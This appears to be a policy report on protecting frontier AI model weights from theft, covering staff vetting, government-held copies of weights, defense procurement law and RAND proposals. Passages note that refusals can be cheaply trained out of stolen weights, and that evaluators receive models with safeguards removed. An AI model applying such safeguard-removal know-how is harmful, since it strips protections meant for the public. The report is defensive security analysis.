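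The review of foreign ownership covers the whole company. If a foreign owner has too much influence, the company may have to keep that owner away from classified work or let approved US citizens vote the owner's shares. This helps limit the risk from investors, which ordinary security standards neglect. Mitch and colleagues compared RAND's recommended measures with five sets of security controls from government and industry, and listed investor vetting among the measures that lack a detailed standard. But the government's remedies are designed to protect classified information, so an investor could satisfy them and still learn a good deal about the developer's commercial research.

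The government also vets the company's senior manager, whereas private security programs seem weaker at guarding against risks from executives. Huxiu reports an estimate that about 90 percent of companies ignore the risk that a foreign intelligence service has compromised an executive, and notes that security teams have no veto.

### How many people near the weights are cleared

Suppose 200 people at a developer can access the core weights, and 20 of them hold clearances because they also work on a classified contract. The government has vetted a tenth of those with access. If the developer has 100 cleared employees in all, the other 80 are in roles such as deployment engineering, sales and management, and their clearances do little to protect the core weights.

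This rough estimate of the benefit uses illustrative figures. Suppose that each of the 200 is equally likely to become a thief, that vetting would stop half of those who would otherwise steal, and that 80 of the 200 are foreign nationals who can't get clearances.

| Measure | People with access | Cleared people with access | Fall in insider risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear those on the contract | 200 | 20 | 5% |
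| Clear every US citizen | 200 | 120 | 30% |
| Cut access, clear nobody | 50 | 0 | 75% |
| Cut access, clear those on the contract | 50 | 20 | 80% |

Halving the number of people with access would reduce insider risk more than clearing all the citizens. This supports the researchers who called for tighter access in response to the recording case. But restricting access slows research, while a clearance barely affects daily work after the initial wait.

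The 5 percent could be too high, because a foreign service that can choose its target will approach someone the government isn't checking. It could be too low if the 20 cleared people are the administrators who can switch off the logs and override the copying limits, because they are more dangerous than the average researcher and vetting them is therefore worth more.

Cost is a small part of the problem. Clearing all 120 citizens at Top Secret would cost about $750,000, which a leading developer could easily afford if the government allowed it to pay.

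### What is public about cleared staff

No frontier developer appears to publish how many of its employees hold clearances, or how many cleared employees can access core weights. OpenAI has promised cleared engineers and safety researchers for its classified agreement but hasn't said how many. Cleared staff at Amazon and an integrator brought Claude to the Secret network, so Anthropic may have needed few cleared employees of its own.

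OpenAI's job advertisement for a senior insider-risk investigator requires a US clearance and at least eight years' experience. In early 2024 it was advertising for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience. Anthropic has posted 33 jobs related to insider threats in 2026, up from 14 in 2025, and OpenAI has posted 22, up from nine, according to counts by the data firm Revelio Labs that Huxiu cites.

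Both companies have also recruited former officials. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes more recent hiring from the intelligence agencies.

A developer that hires such people benefits from vetting that the government has already paid for, even without a contract. These recruits know how foreign intelligence services operate and may spot a spy sooner. But they work in security and on boards, and their clearances give the developer no information about the researchers who handle the weights every day.

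### Why clearances miss people

Clearances depend on a contract's needs. If the contract ends, the company no longer has a reason to sponsor anyone, and the government eventually stops vetting cleared staff unless another sponsor needs them. Anthropic's loss of its defense business shows how quickly that can happen.

Many other employees are ineligible because the government ordinarily clears only US citizens, with rare and limited exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, as Mint reports. Foreign intelligence services may find it easier to pressure some of these employees through family in their home countries, so the clearance system leaves out a group that developers have particular reason to check. Most of these employees pose no danger, and the developers would struggle to do their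 research without them.

Vetting also fails with some of the people it covers. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow for nine years and passed two polygraph tests in that time. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he copied a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013. His case is closer to weight theft, because he was a trusted technical worker who could take files in bulk. Vetting may still be useful, since nobody knows how many spies it turned away or discouraged from applying, but these cases show why RAND's SL3 calls for approval by more than one person as well as trustworthy staff.

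### Proposals to vet developers without a contract

Mitch and colleagues suggest three ways the government could help vet the staff of AI companies that have no classified work.

- **Full clearances.** DCSA would investigate people in sensitive roles because their work matters to the nation, and then enroll them in continuous vetting. This would still exclude foreign nationals.
- **Tailored investigations.** The government would run only selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, and share the findings with the developer, which would decide what to do. Foreign nationals could take part, but DCSA would need new legal authority.
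- **Pass-or-fail screening.** The developer would send names to an agency such as the Department of Homeland Security, which would check them against its databases and answer yes or no.

The screening option has precedents. Chemical plants once had to check staff against the terrorist watchlist, and the checks found at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who were seeking access. Port workers still go through similar checks.

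The tailored investigation looks most useful for protecting core weights, because it could cover everyone with access to them. Some of the necessary screening process already exists. DCSA screens foreign military students in the United States for $96 each, including a biometric check, and charges $79 for a follow-up review after 90 days. Screening 200 researchers at $96 each would cost $19,200.

RAND's main worries are lost talent, false alarms from outdated records, privacy, and extra work for DCSA. DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. The extra work seems the least serious worry, since even 5,000 new cases from AI companies would add only about 3 percent to that total. False alarms matter more, since a researcher who fails a secret check may have no way to learn why or to correct the record. RAND also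 warns that vetting aimed at spies and terrorists may miss carelessness and greed.

In March 2025, Anthropic called for faster clearances for people in the AI industry, mainly so that agencies could share classified threat information with them. Arnold's plan for high-risk models would require their developers' staff to hold federal clearances.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June memorandum on AI in the national security agencies, gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form security partnerships with willing companies. It listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help. The memorandum doesn't require a company to have a contract to take part, and it doesn't create new vetting powers, promise money or require any agency to vet anyone. The 120 days ran out in early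 October, and neither the government nor the developers appear to have announced a vetting program.

A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department took a blunter approach to foreign staff, telling Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US developers from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

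Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, use the episode to argue for published rules that tie the depth of vetting to the sensitivity of the job. An engineer with access to weights or unreleased models would face closer checks than a designer, regardless of nationality. Such rules would protect the core weights more directly than clearances do, because they would be based on what a person can copy. As described in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September covers internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by company boards, but not staff vetting.

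## Copies of model weights held for government use

Cloud companies, contractors and at least one nuclear weapons laboratory hold frontier models on the government's behalf. Each copy is another place where the weights could be stolen, and vetting a developer's employees does not cover people outside the company who can copy them. Nobody publishes a count of these copies, but announcements and press reports identify several.

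### The known copies

Google can serve Gemini to agencies from its own cloud, so the model's weights don't have to leave the company. In the cases below, another organization holds, or probably holds, the weights.

| Where the copy is | Model | Who holds the weights | Who can reach them | What is public about their protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's GovCloud and Secret region | Claude in both; OpenAI's models in GovCloud | Amazon | Amazon's administrators, with clearances in the Secret region | Authorization levels |
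| Google Cloud | Claude | Google | Google's administrators | FedRAMP High |
| Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds | OpenAI's models | Microsoft | Cleared administrators | Authorization levels |
| GenAI.mil | ChatGPT Mil, Grok | An unnamed government cloud for ChatGPT; not stated for Grok | Not stated | Level 5 |
| Palantir's Maven | ChatGPT, Grok; formerly Claude | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing about weights |
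| Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos | OpenAI's o3 | The laboratory | The laboratory's administrators | Armed delivery; no internet connection |
| Sandia's cloud "box" | ChatGPT | Probably Microsoft | Probably Microsoft's administrators | Sandia's questions stay separate |

The table lists administrators because whoever runs a server can usually read its files. Ordinary users type a question and get text back, so the 1.7 million people who have tried GenAI.mil did not gain access to the weights by using it.

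OpenAI's o3 model at Los Alamos is the clearest case of weights leaving a developer's custody. In May 2025, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights. Carrying them by hand avoided sending them over a network, where a spy might intercept them. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on the Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear warheads, oversees the laboratory, and the contractor Triad National Security manages it. Microsoft also took part in the deployment, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*.

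Scientists at the Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore laboratories use the model from their desktop computers. The public account of how Los Alamos protects the weights covers little beyond the briefcases. Neither Los Alamos nor Vox explains who can read the files on Venado, whether the laboratory encrypts them, or whether anything limits how fast data can leave the machine.

It is also a little unclear when Venado moved to the secure network. Vox reports that it moved in August, about three months after the weights arrived, while the laboratory announced that it moved "earlier this year." If Vox is right, the weights spent the summer on a machine that researchers were using for unclassified science, and nobody has described how the weights were protected during that time.

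Los Alamos keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tapes instead of an accessible network. It couldn't store the weights of a model in daily use this way, because chips have to load the weights to run the model. The weights are therefore more exposed than the laboratory's most closely held archives, even though both are in the same complex.

Someone will eventually have to destroy the copy of the o3 weights on Venado. Supercomputers at Los Alamos now last three to five years, according to Vox, so the laboratory may retire Venado, which dates from 2024, between 2027 and 2029. OpenAI has already released much stronger models than o3, so a thief would gain fairly little from this copy unless the laboratory has replaced it with newer weights.

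The government will probably hold more copies of model weights. Moving Venado to the secure network cut off some unclassified projects. That is one reason Los Alamos is getting two more machines, Mission and Vision, which NNSA (2026) announced with the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise. One will serve weapons research and the other less sensitive science, so the laboratory will need two copies of any model that scientists on both machines want to use. NNSA has also approved its first cloud environment for classified nuclear weapons data, developed with Amazon, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. That environment could also host frontier models.

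Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes a separate instance of ChatGPT for sensitive unclassified work, hosted in the laboratory's own "box" in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The box keeps employees' questions away from other customers, but the model's weights presumably stay on Microsoft's machines, not Sandia's.

ChatGPT and Grok have replaced Claude in the Pentagon's Maven system. Emil Michael told reporters on 10 September 2026 that the military had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, Vincent reports. Moving that work does not by itself delete the copies of Claude. Amazon could still keep Claude in its Secret region for agencies outside the Defense Department, and there seems to be no public statement about what happened to the copies the military stopped using.

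### Versions made for government

Some government copies differ from the commercial model, and versions with fewer refusals may be worth more to a thief. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* calls the portal's two new products "custom variants." The phrase could mean new weights, or the same weights on separate servers with different instructions and features. The features ExecutiveGov lists, such as shared projects for ChatGPT Mil and "fast" and "expert" modes for Grok, sound more like changes to the service than to the model.

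In June 2025, Anthropic announced custom models for national security customers and said they refuse less when working with classified information. An intelligence analyst has good reasons to ask about explosives or hacking tools, and a model that refuses such questions is not much use.

An agency can also get fewer refusals without new weights if the developer turns off the filters around the model or agrees to looser terms. Google and OpenAI let the Pentagon use their models for "any lawful government purpose," according to TechRadar. Terms of use would not restrain someone who stole the weights.

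The extra value of a low-refusal version depends on who steals it. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals with a little further training, and researchers have done this to openly published models for a few hundred dollars or less. Avoiding that step would matter little to a major intelligence service, but it might help a criminal group that lacks the skills or chips to do the training. Such a group would also need a lot of computing power just to run a frontier model.

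Versions trained on classified documents could be much more valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a service that stole one might also recover some of the documents. No developer has published enough about its custom models to show whether it trained any of them on classified material.

### Testing before release

The government also gets early access to models to test them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the program now covers five companies, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them of unreleased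 models.

The developers often give CAISI "models that have reduced or removed safeguards," because testers can't measure how much a model knows about nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them. Evaluators from other agencies can take part in the testing. If CAISI received the weights for these models, it would hold the newest and least restricted systems from five companies, which would make it one of the most attractive targets for theft.

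NIST's notice leaves it unclear whether CAISI holds copies of model weights. "Provide CAISI with models" could mean sending the weights or giving evaluators a login. Most testing needs only a login, because the evaluators send questions and study the answers while the model runs on the developer's servers.

Testing in classified environments, which the agreements support, is a harder case. An evaluator can't type a classified question about warhead design into a company's ordinary website. The model has to run on a system accredited for classified data, either a classified cloud that already hosts it or a government machine that receives a copy. An unreleased model is unlikely to be in a classified cloud yet, so classified tests of new models may well create extra copies, even if CAISI itself never holds one.

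President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, based on how capable they are at cyberattacks. The framework would therefore cover the models that would be most dangerous if stolen.

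The order does not mention weights. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on matters that include cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Those requirements would make sense whether the government held the weights or officials only had a login to a powerful hacking tool. The 30-day limit suggests remote access, because a developer can switch off an account when the limit expires, whereas a copy would have to be returned or destroyed, and the order has no rule for that.

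Neither document shows that the government receives weights for testing, and remote access fits the wording of both somewhat better. The terms each developer negotiates would show whether it hands over weights. Remote access has its own risks, as Anthropic found when contractors got hold of a key to Mythos Preview, but the company could cut those users off.

### What an extra copy adds to the risk

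Nobody has published an estimate of how likely a thief is to steal a frontier model's weights in a given year. Illustrative figures can still show how the risks combine.

Suppose the developer's copy of the weights has a 5 percent chance of being stolen each year and a government copy has a 1 percent chance. The chance that both stay safe is 0.95 × 0.99, or 94.05 percent. The government copy therefore raises the annual risk of at least one theft from 5 percent to 5.95 percent, an increase of about a fifth.

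If the developer improves its security until its own risk is 1 percent, the same government copy brings the total to 1.99 percent, nearly double. The table also shows the totals for three government copies at 1 percent risk each and for a single copy with much better protection.

| Developer's own yearly risk | With one government copy at 1% | With three copies at 1% each | With one copy at 0.1% |
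|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.95% | 7.82% | 5.10% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 3.94% | 1.10% |
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 3.07% | 0.20% |

A government copy of the weights adds little risk if the developer's own security is weak, since a thief can steal them from the developer. As the developer approaches SL5, the government copy can become the main risk.

By the same arithmetic, a defense contract must offset the risk from the copy it creates to avoid raising the total. If the developer starts at 5 percent, its own risk must fall to about 4.04 percent to keep the total at 5 percent. Ordinary improvements, such as better login security and threat warnings from the NSA, might achieve that. If the developer starts at 1 percent, its own risk would have to fall to zero. Because that is unrealistic, the contract would also have to make the government copy safer to keep the total from rising.

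These sums assume that the two thefts are independent, so that one makes the other neither more nor less likely. That is doubtful. Amazon may store Claude for both commercial and government customers, and an attacker who found a flaw in software that both environments share could reach both copies. If every theft from the government came with a theft from the developer, the government copy would add no risk, and the total would stay at 5 percent in the first example and 1 percent in the second. If the two thefts never happened in the same year, the totals would be 6 percent and 2 percent. Assuming independence therefore gives a result close to the worst case.

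The assumption also leaves out any effect the government copy has on the developer. If military use made a developer a more tempting target and raised its own risk of theft from 5 to 6 percent, the total risk would be 6.94 percent, and about half of the increase would come from thefts at the developer.

The calculation also treats all thefts as equally harmful. Stealing an old model from a government machine may do much less harm than stealing the developer's newest one, but stealing a custom version that refuses fewer requests or contains traces of classified documents could do more. If losing the custom version would be twice as harmful, a 1 percent chance of theft should count as 2 percent.

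An agency can reduce the added risk by keeping copies for less time. If the 1 percent risk is spread evenly over the year, deleting the copy after six months cuts that risk to about 0.5 percent, and the more secure developer's total risk falls from 1.99 to about 1.5 percent. Deletion costs very little compared with new locks, but someone has to check that the copy is gone, including from backups.

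### Whether classified systems are the safest place

Defenders of government copies can reply that 1 percent is far too high an estimate of the risk, because a classified facility may be the best-protected place a model is ever stored. This argument has considerable merit. The administrators hold clearances, guards control the doors, and the machines have no internet connection. No developer has managed to keep its main research systems offline. If the government copy carries a risk of 0.1 percent, it barely changes the total for a developer whose own risk is 5 percent.

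A copy of the weights held in a secure government facility does not replace the developer's own copy, so it cannot reduce the total risk of theft and may increase it. The argument that secure government storage protects the weights is stronger for a model that exists nowhere else, such as one that a developer trained on classified data inside an accredited system.

Recent testing also raises doubts about the government's security. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, SecurityWeek reports. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. According to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, Anthropic and the NSA ran the test as a controlled exercise, and an unnamed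 official said Mythos found vulnerabilities within hours but did not necessarily exploit them.

The official's version is much less alarming than the senator's, and finding flaws is the purpose of such a test. If the testers started from inside the networks, a foreign hacker would still need a way in first. But a network that relies on isolation may have weak defenses against anyone who gets past that isolation, such as a dishonest employee. The June executive order required the Defense Department and the committee that oversees national security systems to prioritize the cyber defense of those systems within 30 days, which suggests the White House also saw room for improvement.

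Past breaches give mixed evidence about how secure these copies are. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people, including security clearance applicants' forms. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials, and a government review board later judged the breach preventable. In July 2025, about two months after o3 reached Los Alamos, hackers got into NNSA systems through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, though the Energy Department said the breach affected only a small number of systems.

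All three involved ordinary systems connected to the internet, so they are weak evidence about isolated systems. They are better evidence about the unclassified government clouds that host models for agencies, and about the companies that run those clouds.

Isolation has also failed, as in 2008, when an infected flash drive carried malicious software onto a classified US military network. Thefts of hacking tools are a closer parallel to the theft of weights, because hacking tools, like weights, are compact files that work for whoever copies them. A group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools in 2016, and attackers used one of them the next year in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. The group's source has never become public, and the tools may have come from a server outside the agency. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of the CIA's tools, and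 a jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of taking them. He had passed the government's vetting and had access as part of his job.

These cases make it hard to believe that the chance of theft from a classified system is close to zero. They aren't enough to tell whether it is nearer 1 percent or 0.1 percent, because agencies don't announce every loss and hold enormous numbers of secrets, most of which apparently stay secret.

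A developer might also be slow to learn that a government copy had been stolen. By its own account, Anthropic could not see into the isolated system where Claude ran, so it would have had to rely on the contractor or the agency to report a suspicious download.

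## Attempts to extend defense procurement rules to core weights

The Defense Department could refuse to buy a model unless the developer protects its own copies as well as the government's. Congress may already have asked for this. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires security rules for AI contractors and lists model weights among the things to protect. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 is less strict and offers developers help. Mitch and colleagues at RAND have outlined a hypothetical scheme that would require more than either.

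### What section 1513 requires

Section 1513 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI that the Department buys, and then to change the defense purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must cover risks including insiders, poisoned training data, tampering, and the theft of AI systems.

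Under section 1513, the security a contractor needs depends on how badly theft of the technology, or tampering with it, would hurt national security or foreign policy. FedRAMP and the impact levels instead depend on the sensitivity of the government's data. A model that can find unknown security flaws could therefore need strong protection under section 1513 even if the Department used it only to draft letters.

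The act applies its strictest requirements to the most capable systems, which hackers are most likely to want. These requirements must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems." The Department of War's procurement rules define these as systems used for intelligence, cryptology, commanding forces or operating weapons, and other systems that are critical to military missions or hold classified information. The category can include both unclassified systems at impact level 5 and Top Secret networks, so the Department could satisfy the law with security well below SL5, and probably below SL4.

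Congress also told the Department to keep the rules "narrowly tailored" to the technology that each company handles, so a cloud provider that only hosts a model would face different rules from the developer that trains it. The Department must also consider the harm of slowing AI development. This requirement will make it hardest to justify the controls that core weights need most, because those controls slow research.

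### Whether the law reaches the master copy

The act applies to any AI system "acquired by the Department of Defense" and to "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle of such system." The listed components include source code, model weights, training data, the methods used to develop the system, and the software for testing it.

That list is the best argument that the law covers core weights. When an agency buys access to a chatbot, the training data and notes on training methods stay with the developer, so listing those items would have almost no effect if the act covered only the government's system. The rules also bind any company that develops AI for the Department under a "contract or other agreement," a phrase broad enough to include the other transaction agreements of 2025. And when the Department uses the standard model, the developer's master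 copy has the same weights as the government's, so a thief would gain as much from stealing either one.

A developer's lawyers would first cite the stated purpose, which is to reduce risks to the Department "from the use of such technologies." The act also describes the framework as covering AI systems "of the Department of Defense," and research servers belong to the developer. The lawyers could add that the Department bought a service, not the model. Congress also wanted the framework to build on CMMC, which applies only where a contractor keeps the government's information.

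The broad reading fits the text better, though no court has had reason to choose between the two readings. A theft from a research server puts the Department's use at risk, because the thief could study the model for weaknesses. The argument about buying a service is also weak, because federal purchasing rules treat the purchase of services as acquisition. But these points show only that the Department is allowed to write a clause that covers core weights. The tailoring rule and the cost test leave it so much discretion that a clause limited to the government's system would probably also be lawful.

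Even the broad reading does not cover an unreleased model that the Department has not acquired, and that model's weights may be the ones thieves want most.

| What a thief might take | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the government's cloud | Covered | Covered |
| Developer's master copy of the same model | Not covered | Covered |
| Training data, source code and checkpoints for that model | Not covered | Covered |
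| Original model from which the developer made a military version | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Newer model that the Department has not bought | Not covered | Not covered |

The gap may matter less if a developer stores old and new models together, since the same security measures would then protect both. But a developer that wanted to limit what the rules cover could store them separately. Senator Gillibrand's bill on reporting thefts avoids the problem by covering every model that a defense contractor develops.

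The act binds companies that have their own agreement with the Department. To cover a developer that supplies the Department only through Amazon or Palantir, the clause would have to make contractors pass its duties on to their suppliers.

### Deadlines and the CMMC suspension

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the purchasing rule. As Crowell & Moring noted in January, it required only a plan with timelines and an update to Congress by 16 June 2026.

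Section 1512 of the same act covers how the Department secures the AI it uses. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the Department had 180 days, until the same June date, to adopt a policy addressing model tampering, malicious code hidden in saved model files, and model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it many times. The Department then had until 31 August to send Congress a review of its AI security, with a list of any further powers, money or laws it needs. Section 1512 puts no duty on developers, but a candid review could strengthen the case for clauses on core weights.

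The Department owes the update and the review to congressional committees and the act does not require it to publish either, but its purchasing rules are public. When the Department of War reissued its rules on information security and supply chains after a July 2026 change to CMMC, the covering memo listed the executive orders, policy memos and court order behind the revision, but not Section 1513. A clause could still appear elsewhere, but CMMC is a discouraging precedent. CMMC began with the fiscal 2020 defense act and, according to Crowell & Moring, was not finalized until autumn 2025. An AI clause that took as long would arrive around the end of 2031.

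The July change also weakened CMMC, one of the Department's existing schemes. Congress had told the Department to build the AI framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of those schemes. On 13 July the Department's chief information officer suspended the move to CMMC's second phase, which was due to widen outside assessment in November. Program offices may still ask for self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, and contractors must still follow NIST SP 800-171. But contracting officers must remove the suspended requirements from open solicitations, and from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next routine change.

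If the Department built the AI framework on what remains, developers would assess their own compliance. Self-assessment is a poor check on a control that slows research, because the managers who want faster research also employ the assessors.

The idea may survive the suspension. The Department designed CMMC for the whole defense industry, while only a few companies build frontier models. Mitch and colleagues think the small number of developers could allow more direct oversight. The Department could send its own assessors to four or five companies without waiting for CMMC to resume.

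### Security in the June 2026 memorandum

The June memorandum, NSPM-11, deals with theft mainly by offering help. The White House wants its voluntary security partnerships to protect "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies." Besides vetting and threat intelligence, the partnerships may include simulated attacks, better physical security at data centers, and the kind of technical support that defense contractors receive. They may also include joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone," which is close to what Nevo wants from a national program.

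The memorandum never mentions weights, and the only form of theft it names is distillation, which does not involve taking them. But the aim is broad enough to include core weights and even unreleased models. In that respect, the partnerships could reach further than section 1513 does on its broadest reading. They are voluntary, though, so a company that does not want NSA staff in its research systems can decline.

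The White House was willing to use "contractual clauses" to address the risk that a company might disable or change a system the military depends on, but it relied on voluntary partnerships to address the theft of a company's own models.

Several other instructions concern the government's own systems:

- Officials had 90 days, until early September, to plan for AI computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements" and for a test range.
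- Defense and intelligence officials had 120 days to write baseline AI security practices. These are for the "national security enterprise," which the memorandum defines as government agencies, so a developer's research servers fall outside it.
- The same agencies had 120 days to start exchanges of data and models that people can reach from several enclaves. This could mean more copies of the weights, although a shared service that leaves each model in one place would avoid that.
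- A classified annex was due within 90 days, and it could contain stricter terms that the public will not see.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's four principles, one of which covers the confidentiality and integrity of AI systems, will become contract requirements. That principle concerns systems across the government's national security agencies, so it will most likely tighten the protection that government copies already get.

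### The 2027 defense bill

Congress could close the gaps in section 1513 through the next annual defense act, but it has struggled to pass the bill. The House approved its version on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a combined text in late November.

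Two provisions in the House bill cover AI systems across the Department. One would create a program for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise in development. It might cover a theft from a developer if the Department defined an incident broadly. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes the other, which would speed up the security authorization of AI models for the Department's platforms. Faster authorization would leave assessors less time to ask about anything beyond the system under review.

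*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the two chambers' bills and lists several smaller provisions that affect developers. One would change the defense purchasing rules to stop companies from disclosing government data or training commercial models on it, a standard protection for the government's secrets. Another would make the Department report other transaction agreements publicly, as it does ordinary contracts. Outsiders could then track spending under deals like those of 2025, but probably couldn't see the security terms.

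These provisions may not survive, because the bill's prospects are poor. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the bill together with defense spending, on which the two parties are far apart. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain and reports that Democrats have promised close scrutiny of Pentagon contracts. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends, the next Congress will have to start with a new one.

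### RAND's authorization for federal use

Mitch and colleagues propose SecureAI Authorization, a scheme that would make protecting the development environment a condition of selling AI to any federal agency. They say it should prevent unauthorized access to model weights, among other things. It would not need a new law. The White House budget office would extend an existing policy on secure software to AI developers, and a new office within FedRAMP would run the program.

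That office would choose a tier based on the agency's data and how much harm compromising the model *during development* would cause. The proposal's example tiers come directly from RAND's security levels.

| Tier | Example of government data | Security required of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personnel and financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement; security of critical infrastructure | SL4 |
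| High | Secret and Top Secret intelligence and military work | SL5 |

Claude was deployed on the Secret network without any accreditor having to inspect Anthropic's research servers. The High tier would require a developer to reach a security level that nobody has achieved for the same use. If the scheme took effect now, agencies would have to stop using frontier models for classified work or grant exceptions to every developer. Exceptions seem far more likely, and they might become permanent.

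Mitch and colleagues rate SecureAI medium both for the security it would achieve and for how likely developers are to comply. They rate their proposed law for all high-risk developers high on both, even though it aims at roughly SL3 and SL4 and SecureAI's top tier is SL5. The law rates higher because it would apply to every developer above a threshold, whereas a company could avoid SecureAI by not selling to the government, or accept only the lowest tier by staying out of sensitive work. Knowing this, officials would hesitate to set demanding rules.

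The other alternatives do worse on security. An industry-run certification scheme gets medium-low ratings for security and compliance, and voluntary cooperation with the government gets low ratings for both. SecureAI is therefore the strongest option that would not require an act of Congress.

The proposed authorization process would also have trouble keeping up with AI development. Under the proposal, an authorization might last two years, but developers would need a new assessment after major changes to a model, and companies now release important models every few months. Assessors could keep up if they focused on the training systems, which change more slowly than the models, but the proposal does not specify this.

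### Whether a developer would accept the terms

Whether a developer accepted the clause would depend on how much security it demanded and how much business was at stake. The table uses illustrative costs for SL3 and SL4 and the low estimate of $1.4 billion over two years for SL5. It assumes that the developer keeps 20 percent of its government sales as profit and gets no other benefit from the security.

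| Level the clause requires | Added cost over two years | Government sales needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | $50 million | $250 million |
| SL4 | $400 million | $2 billion |
| SL5 | $1.4 billion | $7 billion |

Even if a 2025 defense award paid its full $200 million, it would fall slightly short of covering the SL3 clause. Anthropic's forecast of its discounts implies government sales of about $1.5 billion, which would easily cover SL3 but fall somewhat short of SL4. No developer has enough government business to cover SL5. On these figures, a developer would probably sign an SL3 clause, bargain hard over SL4 and turn down SL5 unless the government paid for it.

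Based on these sums, RAND's scheme would probably give the government more leverage over developers than section 1513. A developer that refused a defense clause would lose its defense sales but could keep selling to civilian agencies, as Anthropic has done since its dispute with the Pentagon. RAND's scheme would cover all federal buyers, so a developer that refused its terms could lose all its government sales.

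A clause that bound every developer selling to the Department would partly answer Anthropic's objection to committing to roughly SL4 unilaterally, though it would not bind rivals that didn't want defense work.

Short of refusing to sign, a developer could sell the Department an older model, store that model's weights separately, and apply the required controls only there. The Department would object, since the memorandum tells agencies to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their own staff. But if officials want the newest models quickly, they will also be tempted to relax the terms.

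### Whether any of it has funding

None of these measures gives a developer money to secure its core weights. Section 1513 requires the Department's plan to identify "resource requirements and funding mechanisms," so officials must at least consider who will pay. Defense authorization acts set policy and spending limits, but the money comes from separate appropriations. Everything in NSPM-11 is subject to the availability of funds. Under the RAND proposal, companies would bear the cost of complying.

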